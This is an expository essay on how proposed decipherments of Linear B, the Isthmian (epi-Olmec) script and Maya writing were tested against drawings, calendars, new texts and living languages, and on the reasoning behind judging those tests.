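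Beattie could still object that Chadwick had picked words that worked and ignored many that made no sense. Chadwick thought most of the unexplained words were names, and estimated that names made up at least 65 percent of the complete words. This would be a convenient excuse if any obscure word could count as a name. But many tablets list single words, each followed by a drawing of a man or a woman and the number 1, and these words are probably names whatever sounds their signs represent.

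Another critic, Saul Levin, devised an extremely strict test for the sign values in 1964. According to Chadwick, about half the values passed, and the rest failed only because Levin could not find the kind of evidence he required.

### How much the spelling rules allow

The rules of November 1952 worried supporters of the decipherment as well as its opponents. Bennett told Ventris that he disliked the freedom to supply missing consonants. Pierre Chantraine, a leading French expert on Greek, accepted the decipherment but thought the rules made it too easy to produce Greek words.

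Critics calculated that one sign could stand for as many as seventy syllables. The sign *ka* might be *ka*, *ga*, *kha*, *kai*, *kal*, *kas* or *kan*, among others. A three-sign word would then have 343,000 possible readings (70 × 70 × 70). Chadwick replied that this greatly exaggerates the reader's freedom. Some signs, such as *mi*, have far fewer possible readings, and a choice for one sign often rules out choices for the next. In *pa-ka-na*, the Greek *phasgana* ("swords"), a reader who puts the missing *s* at the end of the first syllable can't use it again at the start of the second. The result must also be a real word that suits the context.

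The last point helped a Mycenaean clerk more than it helps us, because the clerk knew the language and the people on his lists, whereas a modern scholar has to rely on Greek from centuries later. When Beattie said that nobody could turn the name *qe-ra-di-ri-jo* into Greek, Chadwick suggested *Telandrios*, a name that appears in no ancient source but could have been built from Greek parts. This answers Beattie's challenge, but it also shows how much an ingenious reader can do with these rules.

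Ventris had relied on long words to rule out chance. One eight-sign word came out as *e-te-wo-ke-re-we-i-jo*, "son of Eteocles", and he thought coincidence could hardly explain this when there were 200 billion possible sequences. Beattie wrote, "But given 200 billion variations, anything may happen." Taken literally, his objection is backwards, since more possible sequences make any particular name less likely. But Ventris's figure also overstates the odds against coincidence, because he had a whole archive to search and many other Greek names would have impressed him just as much. On the tripod tablet, by contrast, the drawings had already fixed which word should stand beside which pot.

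Beattie also found three spice names that were not spelled as he expected. Calamint, for example, appears as *ka-da-mi-ta*, although under the rules it should be *ka-ra-mi-ta*. The three made up a third of the list of spices, and he thought they discredited the rest. If the rules let anything pass for Greek, these words should have passed too. But Ventris and Chadwick kept the identifications anyway, an adjustment their rules did not cover.

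Ernst Grumach, a scholar in Berlin, asked in 1957 whether the rules simply made foreign words look Greek. Chadwick answered with a list of words that stand beside drawings, including "tripod", "amphora", "swords" and "horse". He conceded that the supposed helmet could be something else and that the corslet was not very clear. A drawing can test a reading only if people can recognise it without relying on that reading, and the pots meet this condition much better than the armour.

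Another objection was that no scribe would write the same word twice, once in syllables and once as a picture, so the words beside the drawings had to mean something else. Chadwick pointed out that the drawings appear only with numbers, where they show the unit the scribe was counting, much as an English cheque has both "Two Pounds" and "£2".

### The horse tablet and later finds

In spring 1955 Chadwick spent a week in the museum at Heraklion in Crete, looking through trays of neglected fragments from Knossos. One had half a horse's head at its broken edge. A well-known tablet on display, with drawings of horses and foals, was missing its left end. Chadwick took the fragment to the display case, and the two pieces fitted together. He described the join in a letter to Ventris of 7 April, which is in the University of Cambridge's *The Ventris-Chadwick Correspondence*.

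The new piece supplied the first word of each line. One was *i-qo*, an early form of *hippos*, "horse", and the other was *o-no*, the Greek *onos*, "ass". The tablet already had *po-ro*, which matches the Greek for "foal". This test is less independent than Blegen's because Chadwick was applying his own reading. Two-sign words are also easier to match by chance than long ones. The drawings don't distinguish asses from horses, so they confirm only that both lines are about animals of that kind. Even so, the find began to change the mind of Nicholas Platon, the museum's director, who had considered the decipherment unproven.

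More texts appeared after Ventris's death. Archaeologists working beside a new road at Mycenae in the winter of 1957–58 found a list of women that included *a-re-ka-sa-da-ra* and *te-o-do-ra*, the names Alexandra and Theodora. At Knossos, a word that reads *a-sa-mi-to* appeared with a long rectangular object, and Homer's word for a bathtub is *asaminthos*.

Ernst Risch of Zurich proposed that a rare sign, made from *wo* and its mirror image, stood for *dwo*, "two". This value could be tested on a tablet found later at Pylos, where the scribe used the sign for the word "two" and wrote the figure 2 after it.

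Another new tablet weakened Chadwick's evidence that Greeks belonged to the ruling class. He had cited the name of *e-ke-ra₂-wo*, a man of the highest rank at Pylos, as obviously Greek (Ekhelawon). The tablet seemed to spell the name differently, and scholars had meanwhile refined the sound value of one of the name's signs. Chadwick still thought the name could be Greek, but he stopped using it as evidence.

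## The Isthmian script and its two contested tests

Ventris and Chadwick could go back to the archives of Pylos, Knossos and Mycenae for more evidence, but scholars of the Isthmian script of southern Mexico have only twelve texts. Justeson (2012), in *Mesoamerican Writing Systems*, counts only six with a legible stretch of signs that isn't part of a date. Pérez de Lara and Justeson (2006), in *Photographic Documentation of Monuments with Epi-Olmec Script/Imagery*, expect a new text about once every ten to twenty years. Each unseen text is therefore a valuable test, and two have come to light since a pair of American scholars announced a decipherment in 1993. One of the decipherers called the result of the first test a proof, while two critics reported that the second test had produced nonsense.

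The oldest of these few texts is on a potsherd from between 450 and 300 BC, and one of the latest is on a stone monument of AD 468. The decipherers call the script epi-Olmec because they connect it with the heirs of the Olmecs, an earlier people of Mexico's Gulf Coast. Their critics prefer "Isthmian", after the Isthmus of Tehuantepec, although Justeson points out that no text has been found in the isthmus itself.

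### The La Mojarra stela and the 1993 decipherment

Most of the evidence for the script comes from a four-ton basalt slab recovered from a river at La Mojarra, Veracruz, in 1986. The carving shows an elaborately dressed man in profile with 21 columns of signs around him. Brigham Young University gives a count of roughly 400 signs, Diehl's *Death Gods, Smiling Faces and Colossal Heads* gives more than 500, and Universidad Veracruzana's *Stele of La Mojarra* gives 577. Such counts depend partly on whether a compound shape is one sign or two, which a decipherer has to decide before assigning values to the signs.

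For several years the museum in Xalapa kept the slab, or stela, in a storeroom as a possible modern forgery. Diehl compares the shallow, scratchy signs to graffiti but reports that most authorities now accept them as ancient. The university's catalogue still describes the question as open.

John Justeson, an anthropologist at the State University of New York at Albany, and Terrence Kaufman, a linguist at the University of Pittsburgh, published *A Decipherment of Epi-Olmec Hieroglyphic Writing* in *Science* in March 1993. They identified the language of the stela as pre-proto-Zoquean. Linguists can reconstruct proto-Zoquean by comparing its descendants, the several Zoquean languages still spoken in southern Mexico. Pre-proto-Zoquean is an older stage that keeps features proto-Zoquean had lost.

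Justeson and Kaufman had no bilingual text, but the stela has two dates in the Long Count, a running count of days that the Maya also used. The dates correspond to AD 143 and 156, and they identified the numerals and the signs for particular days. However, anyone can work out a date without knowing the language, so the dates were no better evidence for the sounds of the other signs than the numerals on the Assyrian cylinder had been. In *The Tuxtla Script*, Sylvia Méluzin tried to get more from the dates by treating the calendar signs as one half of a bilingual and the corresponding names in the Yucatec Maya calendar as the other, but this gave her only four names to start from.

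Justeson and Kaufman relied more on grammar. Down To Earth's *Ancient Mexican script yields up its secrets* (1993) explains that the same signs kept appearing at the beginnings and ends of columns. The two men took these signs to mark the start or end of a clause, and compared the pattern with the known grammar of Mixe-Zoquean, the language family that includes Zoquean. Similarly, if many words in an unread text end in the same sign, a decipherer who thinks the language is English may try *-s* or *-ed* and carry that sound into every other word with the sign. Someone who thinks it is Turkish will try a different ending and get different words.

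Justeson and Kaufman derived other sound values from reconstructed vocabulary. For example, some examples of the sign *sa* have markings that resemble face paint, and they derive its sound from *sa'sa'*, a reconstructed word for a nobleman. A decipherer who expected a Mayan language might look at the same picture and think of *ajaw*, "lord", which starts with a different sound.

The values therefore depend heavily on the choice of language. Justeson and Kaufman said they had identified the language by combining archaeological evidence with grammatical analysis. They then used the language to interpret the grammar, so their reasoning was partly circular. Ventris reasoned in a similar way with Greek, but he had sorted his signs into rows and columns before he considered Greek, and he could check the results against the drawings.

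In the decipherers' reading, the man on the stela is a warrior called Harvester Mountain Lord, who became king after years of fighting and ritual. By 1997 they had deciphered about 80 percent of the text, according to the University at Albany's *Translates Hieroglyphs*. Schuster's *Epi-Olmec Decipherment* (1997) reports that they also believed the battles followed the position of Venus in the constellation Scorpius. Astronomers can calculate where Venus was on any date, so matches could be outside evidence for the reading. But Venus takes about a year on average to go round the zodiac, so on a random day it has roughly a one in twelve chance of being in a given constellation, and a single match would mean little. Several matches would be impressive if the decipherers had chosen Venus and Scorpius before they looked.

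Justeson and Kaufman knew that they needed more than one text. They used the Tuxtla Statuette, a small greenstone figure with an inscription, as an independent control, but scholars had known it since 1902, so it was hardly unseen. *An independent test of Epi-Olmec decipherment*, an unpublished article by Kaufman and Justeson (1994), also deals with at least some material that was already known. It covers the potsherd that archaeologists excavated at Chiapa de Corzo in the 1960s and the O'Boyle "mask", a clay object in a private collection. The O'Boyle text has about 23 signs, some so small and unclear that it is hard to tell where one ends and the next begins. Texts like these can still expose a bad reading if they played no part in making it, but they are very short, and the decipherers were checking their own work.

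### The worn column on the side

In September 1995 the museum's new director, Sara Ladrón de Guevara, decided to put the stela on public display. While staff were preparing it, the geologist Fernando Muñiz noticed that some of the "erosion lines" on one side ran the wrong way. The archaeologist Sergio Vásquez recognised them as the remains of writing. Justeson and Kaufman learned of this column of writing in March 1996. They examined it at night under artificial light and identified most of the signs.

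*A Newly Discovered Column in the Hieroglyphic Text on La Mojarra Stela 1* (Justeson and Kaufman 1997) reports a nearly complete transcription and translation. The column has 34 signs by Schuster's count and 35 by Pérez de Lara and Justeson's, and it enlarged the known corpus by about seven percent. In Schuster's summary of the translation, the ruler had held a certain title for 12 or 13 years and could turn himself into an animal. The translation also includes an allusion to a human sacrifice, perhaps that of his brother-in-law in AD 157.

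The article claimed only that the column confirmed various aspects of the decipherment. Kaufman went further, telling Schuster that being able to read such a long sequence with the existing values and spelling rules "amounts to a proof of the correctness of our decipherment".

The test did have strengths. Justeson and Kaufman had published their decipherment four years earlier. Other people found the column, and there was only one, so nobody could have picked it from a large archive because it happened to work. Justeson and Kaufman also left the ruler's title untranslated, which suggests they were unwilling to force a meaning onto every sign. A wrong table could also have failed the test, for example by producing a string of endings that no Zoquean speaker would combine.

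The discovery also counts against the stela being a forgery, because a forger would have had little reason to carve an extra column and then wear it down so much that nobody noticed it for nine years.

But the column was not very independent of the text that Justeson and Kaufman had started from. It is on the same stone, it concerns the same king, and most of its signs also appear on the front. Some of its content was also familiar, since the front already mentioned the sacrifice and, as Pérez de Lara and Justeson note, the Tuxtla Statuette ends with a similar claim about transformation. Such repeated material adds little evidence, like the stock phrases about burnt cities in 1857.

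The 12 or 13 years also support the reading less than they seem to. They match the interval between the two dates on the front, but a matching numeral doesn't show how any other sign sounded. It is also unclear what was being counted. Schuster says the ruler held a title for that long, whereas Pérez de Lara and Justeson describe a 13-year-old king. The interpretation may have changed, or one summary may be careless. On the tripod tablet, a drawing could have settled this kind of question.

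The damage gave the decipherers further freedom. Pérez de Lara and Justeson explain that low-angle light brings out worn carving, but on a battered surface it also brings out every scratch, which makes it hard to tell writing from weathering. Justeson and Kaufman already knew what each sign was supposed to mean when they tried to recognise it. If a worn patch could be either of two signs, they would tend to see the one that completed a word. If ten of the 35 signs were doubtful in this way (ten is an invented figure), they would have 1,024 versions of the column to choose from.

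Justeson later published photographs of the worn signs, each next to what seems to be the same sign on the front. That lets other people check the identifications, though they too will be looking for a sign they have just been shown. It would have been safer to have someone who didn't know the values draw the column first, and then apply the reading to that drawing.

"Proof" is therefore much too strong a word. Justeson and Kaufman ran a test that their reading could have failed and found that it passed, but they also decided what many of the signs were and whether the translation was acceptable.

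### A mask of unknown origin

The second test used a stone mask in the style of Teotihuacan, an ancient city near modern Mexico City, with an Isthmian text on its back. The mask belonged to a private collector, and nobody knows exactly where it was found. A preliminary drawing of the text circulated in the summer of 2002. Mesoweb (2004) counts 101 signs, and Pérez de Lara and Justeson count 104. The text is the second-longest in Isthmian and about three times as long as the worn column.

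Stephen Houston, an archaeologist then at Brigham Young University, and Michael Coe published their study of the mask, "Has Isthmian Writing Been Deciphered?", in the journal *Mexicon* in December 2003. They replaced the signs on the mask with Justeson and Kaufman's values to see whether the result made sense. Houston told his university that the result was "a nonsensical pattern". He said in an interview with Rice, in *BYU archaeologist helps disprove scholars' deciphering claims*, that the values "didn't work at all".

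The mask was a better test than the column in several ways. The decipherment had been published ten years earlier, the mask was a different object from a different time, and the people who applied the values had no stake in whether they worked. Coe called the mask a "test case" for the decipherment.

But no table made in 1993 could have included values for 25 of the text's 101 signs, because they had never appeared before. Suppose these signs are scattered evenly through the text, and Justeson and Kaufman had values for 80 percent of the rest, as they did on the stela. A reader could then give values to about 60 of the 101 signs. The chance that four signs in a row all have values would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 percent. Under these assumptions, even a perfectly correct table would leave most of the text readable only in fragments.

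Brigham Young University presents the new signs as a further problem for the decipherment because, it says, Justeson and Kaufman took Isthmian signs to stand for syllables, not words. Other accounts of their work describe both kinds of sign. Down To Earth mentioned signs for syllables and words in 1993, and the University at Albany mentioned word signs for the sunrise, the stars and the planets. New word signs keep appearing as scribes write about new subjects, while a set of syllable signs is soon complete. The language in the decipherment has 11 consonants and six vowels, so 66 signs would cover every combination of one consonant and one vowel. The new signs on the mask show how little of the script anyone knew, but they fit Justeson and Kaufman's mixed system well enough.

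The mask is also younger than the stela, which dates from about AD 159. Houston put it between AD 300 and 500 in one account and between 200 and 500 in the other. Justeson prefers a date between 386 and 523. The gap is probably between 40 and 365 years. English speakers can follow most of Shakespeare after four centuries, so time alone shouldn't have turned a readable text into nonsense. But spelling and the shapes of signs may have changed, and some of the "new" signs could be later forms of old ones.

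The missing findspot is a more serious problem. If the mask came from a community that used the same signs for another language, as Akkadian scribes did with Sumerian signs, a Zoquean reading would fail on the mask even if it were right for the stela. The mask might also be a forgery, since it comes from a private collection and has no excavation record.

Houston and Coe were not neutral judges either. Houston told Rice that he had gone through the published arguments and found them "flimsy and unconvincing", and that the decipherment had, "not surprisingly", failed on the mask. They also knew much less about Zoquean than the decipherers did. Both are best known for their work on the Maya, whereas Kaufman had spent much of his career documenting Mexican languages and helped direct a project that covered six Zoquean languages. Someone who applies a table of sign values mechanically can miss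 words that a specialist would see. In Linear B, for example, *ka-ko* looks like nonsense to a reader who doesn't know the spelling rules that make it *khalkos*, "bronze".

The sign numbering was another source of error. According to Mesoweb, Houston and Coe labelled the signs with catalogue numbers that Martha Macri and Laura Stark had published in 1993. A reader therefore has to match each sign on the mask with a catalogue number, then match that number with one of Justeson and Kaufman's sound values. A mistake at either step would put a wrong sound into the text even if the decipherment were right.

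### How Justeson and Kaufman responded

Kaufman and Justeson defended the decipherment in 2004 and 2009. According to Zender, they appealed to a consensus among the people most familiar with the evidence. He doesn't think this answers the criticism. All four translators in 1857 seem to have made the same mistake, which is a reason to agree with him.

Pérez de Lara and Justeson call the mask a major addition to the corpus. In his 2012 survey, Justeson discusses it together with the monument of AD 468 and says that neither text has any evidence about the archaic features that distinguish pre-proto-Zoquean from later Zoquean. By the decipherers' own account, then, the mask can't be used to test their most specific claim about the language.

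Houston and Coe had found nonsense in the mask's text, but Justeson and Kaufman eventually published a full study of it. Justeson (2025) lists the study in his curriculum vitae as a chapter of about 28,400 words, published in 2019, that pays special attention to the ritual practices mentioned in Isthmian texts.

That can't count as a second, successful test, because the mask was no longer an unseen text. Its 25 new signs appear nowhere else in the corpus, so anyone who gives them values must rely on the mask itself, for instance by asking which sound or word would complete the phrase around them. Values found this way may be right, but testing them requires another text.

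A better test was possible in the summer of 2002. Justeson and Kaufman could have translated the preliminary drawing and deposited the result in a sealed envelope, as Talbot did in 1857. A second specialist in Zoquean could then have translated it using only the published values. If the two translations had differed badly, Justeson and Kaufman could not easily have blamed their critics' ignorance of the language. A match would have required Houston and Coe to explain how two people got the same message from wrong sign values.

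### Who decides what makes sense

In both tests, the people who judged the result already had a firm opinion, and their verdict agreed with it. This makes each result weaker than it sounds, even if everyone was honest, and simple arithmetic shows by how much.

A result supports a reading to the extent that it was more likely if the reading is right than if it is wrong. Suppose Justeson and Kaufman had a 95 percent chance of finding a sensible translation of the worn column if their values were right, but still had a 60 percent chance if the values were wrong, because of the familiar phrases and damaged signs. Their success then multiplies the odds in favour of the decipherment by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6. Now suppose Houston and Coe had a 95 percent chance of finding nonsense on the mask if the values were wrong, but still had a 60 percent chance if they were right, because so many signs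 had no value. Their verdict then multiplies the odds by 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63.

With these percentages, the two results cancel out exactly, so someone who gave the decipherment an even chance in 1996 should still give it an even chance after both tests. Nobody knows the true percentages, and a supporter or a critic could reasonably choose others. But neither result can change the odds much if the scorers would probably have reported it whether or not the decipherment was right. On the tripod tablet, by contrast, a wrong table had almost no chance of putting "three-eared" beside the pots with three handles, so success there raised the odds enormously.

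The word "nonsensical" also covers several different failures. The values may spell strings of syllables that match no Zoquean word, real words in an order that the grammar forbids, or a grammatical sentence about something that seems out of place on a mask. The first would count against the decipherment if the reader had applied the spelling rules properly. The third would depend entirely on what the scorer thinks ancient Mexicans wrote about. A text in which a king turns into an animal shows the risk of relying on that, since ritual texts can look strange even when the translation is correct.

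Counting would have reduced the need for such judgements. Before looking at the mask, both sides could have agreed on a list of reconstructed Zoquean words and endings and on the spelling rules. They could then have counted how many of these the 1993 values produced on the mask, and repeated the count many times with the same values randomly reassigned to the signs. If the 1993 values gave 20 matches and the random assignments averaged 18, the test would have added very little support for the decipherment. If the random assignments averaged five, the matches would have been hard to attribute to chance. This control keeps the text in its original order, so it avoids the weakness of Raj's test on the Indus seals, where his team scrambled the signs themselves.

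### A Huastecan reading as a control

In 2020, Vonk asked whether another language would fit the texts equally well, rather than whether the Zoquean reading made sense. He chose proto-Huastecan, a Mayan language with no known relation to Zoquean. Justeson and Kaufman had said the texts did not fit a Mayan language.

Vonk did not believe his own Huastecan "decipherment". He put it in an appendix, written as a separate what-if paper by an imaginary author who had never come across the objections in his main chapter. Vonk reports that the language of the texts can be consistently identified as proto-Huastecan, and concludes that the inscriptions offer no evidence that their writers spoke a Mixe-Zoquean language.

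His main chapter suggests why this can happen. As with Linear B, properly testing a sign's value requires the sign to occur in many different words, and repeated phrases lengthen a corpus without adding new combinations of signs. According to Wikipedia's *Isthmian script*, he argues that the Isthmian corpus is too small relative to its rate of repetition.

Vonk turns this into a quick test of whether a script can have a single, uncontroversial decipherment. He hypothesizes that this requires his measure to be far below one tenth (*q*<sub>W</sub> ≪ 0.1). Chadwick's code of GOD and DOG shows the same effect on a small scale, because its four words were not enough to determine which of two sets of values was right.

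Much depends on how good the Huastecan reading is. Vonk judged its consistency himself, as Justeson and Kaufman judged theirs. If he needed many more alternative values and omitted sounds than they did, the Zoquean reading would be better, and the inscriptions would offer some evidence for it after all. A fair comparison would count such adjustments in both readings.

Kaufman could also object that Vonk has shown only how easy it is to fit a reading to the texts. By 2020 the worn column and the mask had both been public for years, so the Huastecan reading was never tested on an unseen text, whereas the Zoquean one was tested on the column in 1996. This objection is fair, and someone could test it by working out Huastecan values from the front of the stela alone, fixing them, and then applying them to the side. If these values also produced a sensible translation, the success of 1997 would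 be almost no evidence for the Zoquean reading. If they failed, Justeson and Kaufman's claim would be much stronger than it is now.

Vonk's argument makes the mask less likely to clearly confirm or refute the 1993 values. If the texts are loose enough to be read in two unrelated languages, a determined reader can probably use those values to find some sense on the mask, while an unsympathetic one can stop at the first gap. Houston and Coe's result would then be weak evidence about whether the values are right. It would still undermine Kaufman's claim of proof, since other scholars should get more than nonsense from a proven reading.

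Even scholars close to Justeson can be cautious about the language. Mora Marin (2018), who wrote his dissertation under Justeson and helped him draw the stela in 1997, studied the early writing of Izapa, another site in southern Mexico. He concluded that there is not yet enough evidence there to decide between Mixe-Zoquean and Mayan.

### Eight signs shared with the Maya

Zender, who holds decipherments to Coe's five conditions, discusses the Isthmian case in a footnote. He notes that Justeson and Kaufman had no text in two scripts, no large corpus and no known names of people or places. They relied on the region's shared calendar, a few signs shared with Maya writing, and the reconstructed grammar and vocabulary of the language they assumed the texts were written in. He reports the complaint that this leaves a reader too much freedom, and thinks some doubt must remain until a bilingual text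 or something similar is found.

He also notes, in the decipherers' favour, that at least eight signs in their table have the same form as Maya signs with similar values: *ku*, *'i*, *'u*, *ji*, *jo*, *na*, *ye* and *yu*. (The apostrophe stands for a catch in the throat, as in the middle of "uh-oh".) Scholars can read Maya writing independently of the Isthmian script, so these matches are the closest thing to outside evidence for the Isthmian syllables.

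The strength of the match as evidence depends on how Justeson and Kaufman arrived at the eight values. Comparison with other scripts was one of their methods, and any value they borrowed from Maya writing was bound to match it. If they had instead worked out all eight from Isthmian grammar before looking at the Maya signs, the match would be excellent evidence. With 66 possible syllables, a value chosen at random would agree with the Maya one about once in 66 tries, so eight agreements would be far beyond chance.

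We would also need to know how many Isthmian signs look like Maya signs but have different values in the table. Different scripts often use the same shape for different sounds. The Greek letter that looks like a Latin P, for example, stands for *r*. Eight matches out of nine similar-looking signs would be impressive, but eight out of forty would be much less so. By Zender's count, Linear B and the later Cypriot script share at least six signs with the same form and value, but Ventris's readings of those signs also had to make sense alongside the drawings on the tablets.

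Even if all eight values are right, they support the Zoquean reading less than they seem to. They would show that Justeson and Kaufman had the correct sounds for part of the script, but not which language those sounds spell. Signs that the Maya used for their own language would suit Vonk's Huastecan at least as well as Zoquean.

Scholars had begun to decipher Anatolian hieroglyphs, a script from what is now Turkey, before a bilingual text came to light in the 1940s. Zender says the text confirmed their general approach, but they had to revise many of the sign values and even their view of which languages the script's language was related to. The Isthmian decipherment could likewise be right in part. Coe thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find a text in both Maya and Isthmian. The writer Andrew Robinson, quoted on Wikipedia, would settle for another Isthmian text as substantial as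 the one from La Mojarra.

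## Maya signs tested against pictures, calendars and living languages

Excavators and looters find new Maya inscriptions every year, while specialists in the Isthmian script may wait a decade or two for one. Anyone who proposes a value for a Maya sign can therefore expect colleagues to test it on texts found later. Many of these texts have pictures beside them or dates that can be checked by arithmetic. In the 1950s, however, the most influential scholar of Maya writing read signs by a method that no new text could contradict.

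### Two readings of the "dog" signs

In 1876 the French scholar Léon de Rosny noticed that the same pair of signs appeared with each of four dogs pictured in the Dresden Codex, one of the few surviving Maya books. He concluded that the pair meant "dog". Later scholars accepted this but disagreed about what each sign contributed.

J. Eric S. Thompson took the first sign to be the dog's ribs and the second to mean death. In Mexican belief, a dog that was killed when its master died led him to the land of the dead, so Thompson thought the combination made sense as a symbol. By 1959 he was calling the second sign a symbol of sacrifice.

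Yuri Knorozov, a Soviet ethnographer, had proposed in 1952 that the signs were simply the syllables *tzu* and *lu*. If the last vowel is silent, they spell *tzul*, a word for "dog" in colonial dictionaries of Yucatec, the Mayan language of Yucatán. He then used the same values elsewhere:

- *tzu-lu* gives *tzul*, "dog", with a picture of a dog.
- *bu-lu-ku* gives *buluk*, "eleven", where the calendar requires that number.
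- *ku-tzu* gives *kutz*, "turkey", with a picture of a turkey.

Suppose that the second "dog" sign were really *ma*. "Eleven" would become *bu-ma-ku*, and Knorozov would have had to find a new word for it or give up the value. The pictures and the arithmetic had already fixed the three meanings, so he couldn't escape by changing the translation. (These words don't test every value equally. *Tzu*, *lu* and *ku* each occur twice, but *bu* occurs only once.)

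Thompson's reading carried no such risk. The sign he connected with death or sacrifice also appears in "eleven", and his "ribs" sign also appears in "turkey". He could have looked for a link between eleven and sacrifice, or decided that the sign meant something else there, because his method set no limit on the associations a sign could have. Zender quotes Knorozov's complaint that such a decipherment "cannot help us make sense out of any other hieroglyph". Thompson also believed that the signs had meaning only for people who had "soaked themselves in Maya culture", which gave him a ready answer to any critic who saw no link.

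A symbolic reading can be tested. If Thompson had claimed that the second sign always marks death, its use in "eleven" would have been evidence against that claim. Maya scribes did use many signs for whole words, and he was right about what the pair meant.

The case for Knorozov's readings was also weaker in the 1950s than it looks now. Penn Museum's *Maya Hieroglyphs* describes the early support from other words in the Maya books but adds that "real proof was lacking". Maya Decipherment's *The Queen's Tomb at El Peru* calls the spelling of "eleven" well outside normal conventions and unknown anywhere else. According to UNC Libraries' *Yuri V. Knorozov (1922–1999)*, Thompson's opposition and Cold War suspicion of a Soviet scholar also delayed acceptance. In *Systems of Hieroglyphic Writing in Middle America and Methods of Deciphering Them*, Thompson (1959) regretted that nobody had both "a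 thorough grasp of the subject and an unbiased attitude".

The evidence improved after 1960, when Tatiana Proskouriakoff showed that the stone monuments record the lives of kings, so scholars could look for kings' names. Scribes wrote the name of Pacal, a seventh-century king of Palenque, sometimes as a picture of a shield (*pacal* in Maya) and sometimes as *pa-ca-la*, with a silent final vowel as in *tzu-lu*. Knorozov had worked mainly on the painted books, so the spelling on the monuments was a good test of his principle.

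Penn Museum cites a second name as confirmation, that of a Tikal king it calls Ah Cacau, or "Lord Chocolate". Scholars have since abandoned that reading, and Zender calls the king Jasaw Chan K'awiil. Scholars had a second way to arrive at Pacal's name, through the shield, but nothing comparable for Lord Chocolate.

Zender reports that 19 of the 20 phonetic signs and words Knorozov proposed in a 1958 article still hold. That very good score is probably not typical of his work. Knorozov mentions in *The Problem of Deciphering Mayan Writing* that he had published readings of 150 signs in 1955, and the 20 may have been the ones he trusted most.

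The same article discusses an attempt by mathematicians in Siberia to decipher the script by computer in 1960. They read 64 words and proposed new values for only three signs. Knorozov thought this agreement showed that objective study leads to the same result whoever does it. But he also noticed that many of the computer's errors had already appeared in earlier publications. Like the Assyrian translators' shared mistake in 1857, these repeated errors suggest that the two decipherments were not fully independent.

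### Three animals dressed as scribes

A painted Maya vase from the Motul de San José region of Guatemala shows a dog, an opossum and a vulture dressed as scribes. Each has a short caption that ends with the animal's name. Scholars had published values for all the signs in these names by 1990, and the earliest study of the vase that Zender cites dates from 2008.

| Picture | Signs | Word | Where the values came from |
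|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | *OOK-ki* | *ook* | *OOK* from a sixteenth-century list of day names; *ki* from Fox and Justeson, 1984 |
| Opossum | *u-chu* | *uch* | *u* from Stuart, 1990; *chu* from Knorozov, 1967 |
| Vulture | *u-su* | *us* | *u* from the sixteenth-century manuscript and Knorozov, 1952; *su* from Justeson, 1984, as *so* or *su*, and Stuart, 1987 |

Capitals mark a sign for a whole word. The *ki* after *OOK* repeats its final *k*, which helps the reader choose the right word. *Ook* and *tzul* are both words for a dog. The captions for the opossum and the vulture use different signs for *u*, so together they test four syllable signs.

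A rough calculation shows why this is hard to put down to luck. Suppose that there are 100 possible syllables and that the values in the table are random. Two signs can then spell 10,000 different combinations. If a generous reader would accept any of 20 words from various Mayan languages as a name for the opossum, the chance of a match is 20 in 10,000, or one in 500. For the opossum and the vulture together it is one in 250,000. (The 100 and the 20 are invented, but the result would still be tiny with less favourable figures.)

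Several scholars had worked out these values from other texts over nearly forty years, and any who had not seen the vase could not have adjusted a value to suit it. The main weakness is that the vase is in a private collection. Blegen could show when his team had dug up the tripod tablet and where it had been ever since. Without such records, it is harder to rule out that a modern painter who knew the published values painted the text. Zender also picked the vase as an especially clear example, but he describes it as one of hundreds of similar checks.

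### Three contexts for one sign

Few signs can be tested this neatly. For the rest, decipherers use David Stuart's rule of three independent contexts. Stuart worked out many of the Maya syllable signs. Zender explains that a single example might be a scribe's mistake. If two examples conflict, a decipherer can't tell which is wrong, but a third can break the tie. The contexts must also be different words, not copies of one name.

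Zender's study of the syllable *me* illustrates the rule. The sign has only 15 reasonably secure examples, dating from AD 680 to 803. Other scholars had suggested that it stood for the syllable *bu* or the word *buch*. Zender proposed *me* in 2001 and later set out the evidence in roughly this order.

He began with a sixteenth-century list in which a Maya scribe had written a similar sign for the Spanish letter *m*. The letter's Spanish name is *eme*, and the scribe usually wrote only the second syllable of two-syllable letter names, which suggested that the sign was read *me*.

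Next he looked at the sign's neighbours, which are nearly always syllables with the vowel *e*, such as *te*, *se* and *k'e*. Maya scribes tended to put signs with this vowel together, so the unknown sign probably ended in *e* too. This counts against *bu*, which would break the pattern almost everywhere.

He then tried *me* in the texts themselves. He set aside five of the examples because they were damaged or because their context couldn't confirm any value. The rest gave four main words:

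- ***Met*, "nest".** An engraved shell in Berlin shows a macaw, and the text beside it has the bird talking about "my nest", spelled *me-te*.
- ***Mek'*, "embrace".** A tablet at Palenque describes a building that "embraced" a new king when he took the throne.
- ***K'esem*, "sharpened".** Two monuments dedicated on the same day in 795 name a captive called Sharpened Flint.
- ***Tem*, "bench".** A doorway text at Copan mentions a stone bench, and the temple has a carved bench more than six metres long.

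Together with the list, this makes five contexts, of which *tem* is probably the strongest. Scholars already knew the word from earlier texts, where scribes spelled it *te-mu* or *te-ma*. The Copan temple has at least 17 spellings in which the last vowel matches the one before it, so we would expect *te-me* there.

*Mek'* also does well, because several living languages use it for hugging or for carrying a baby. The resulting image of a building embracing a king suits the tablet, which twice describes the building putting a king on his throne, though it may seem strange or even nonsensical out of context.

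The shell comes closest to a held-out test, since its photograph began to circulate only around 2005, four years after Zender had proposed *me*. The translation is less secure. *Met* means "nest" only in Ch'ol, and in related languages it can mean a crown, a bracelet or a ring of cloth for carrying pots. Zender argues that all of these are bent into a circle, and notes that the English word "bagel" also goes back to a verb meaning "to bend". This is plausible, but it leaves him free to adjust the translation, and the picture confirms the macaw better than the nest.

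The captive's name is the weakest of the four. Zender read it differently in 2002 because the *me* sign had changed shape by 795, and he mistook this late form for another sign that it resembles. He corrected the mistake after proposing *me*, so he may have been more inclined to see the sign he was looking for. The root *k'es* is also uncommon in Mayan languages.

Zender considered the sign's appearance last. He thinks the sign shows a snail shell and comes from *mech*, a Ch'orti' word for "shell". If he had started with the picture, he could have looked for any object whose name suited him, much as Thompson did with the ribs.

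Other scholars had put *me* in their sign lists long before Zender published this evidence in full in 2017. Their agreement at the time was therefore weaker evidence for outsiders than the texts are now.

### What a speaker community adds

Much of this testing depends on a *speaker community*, the people who use or used a language. Their shared usage, records and descendants limit what its signs can mean. AI agents that invent a code have no such community. The Maya community helps in three ways, each of which rules out different mistakes.

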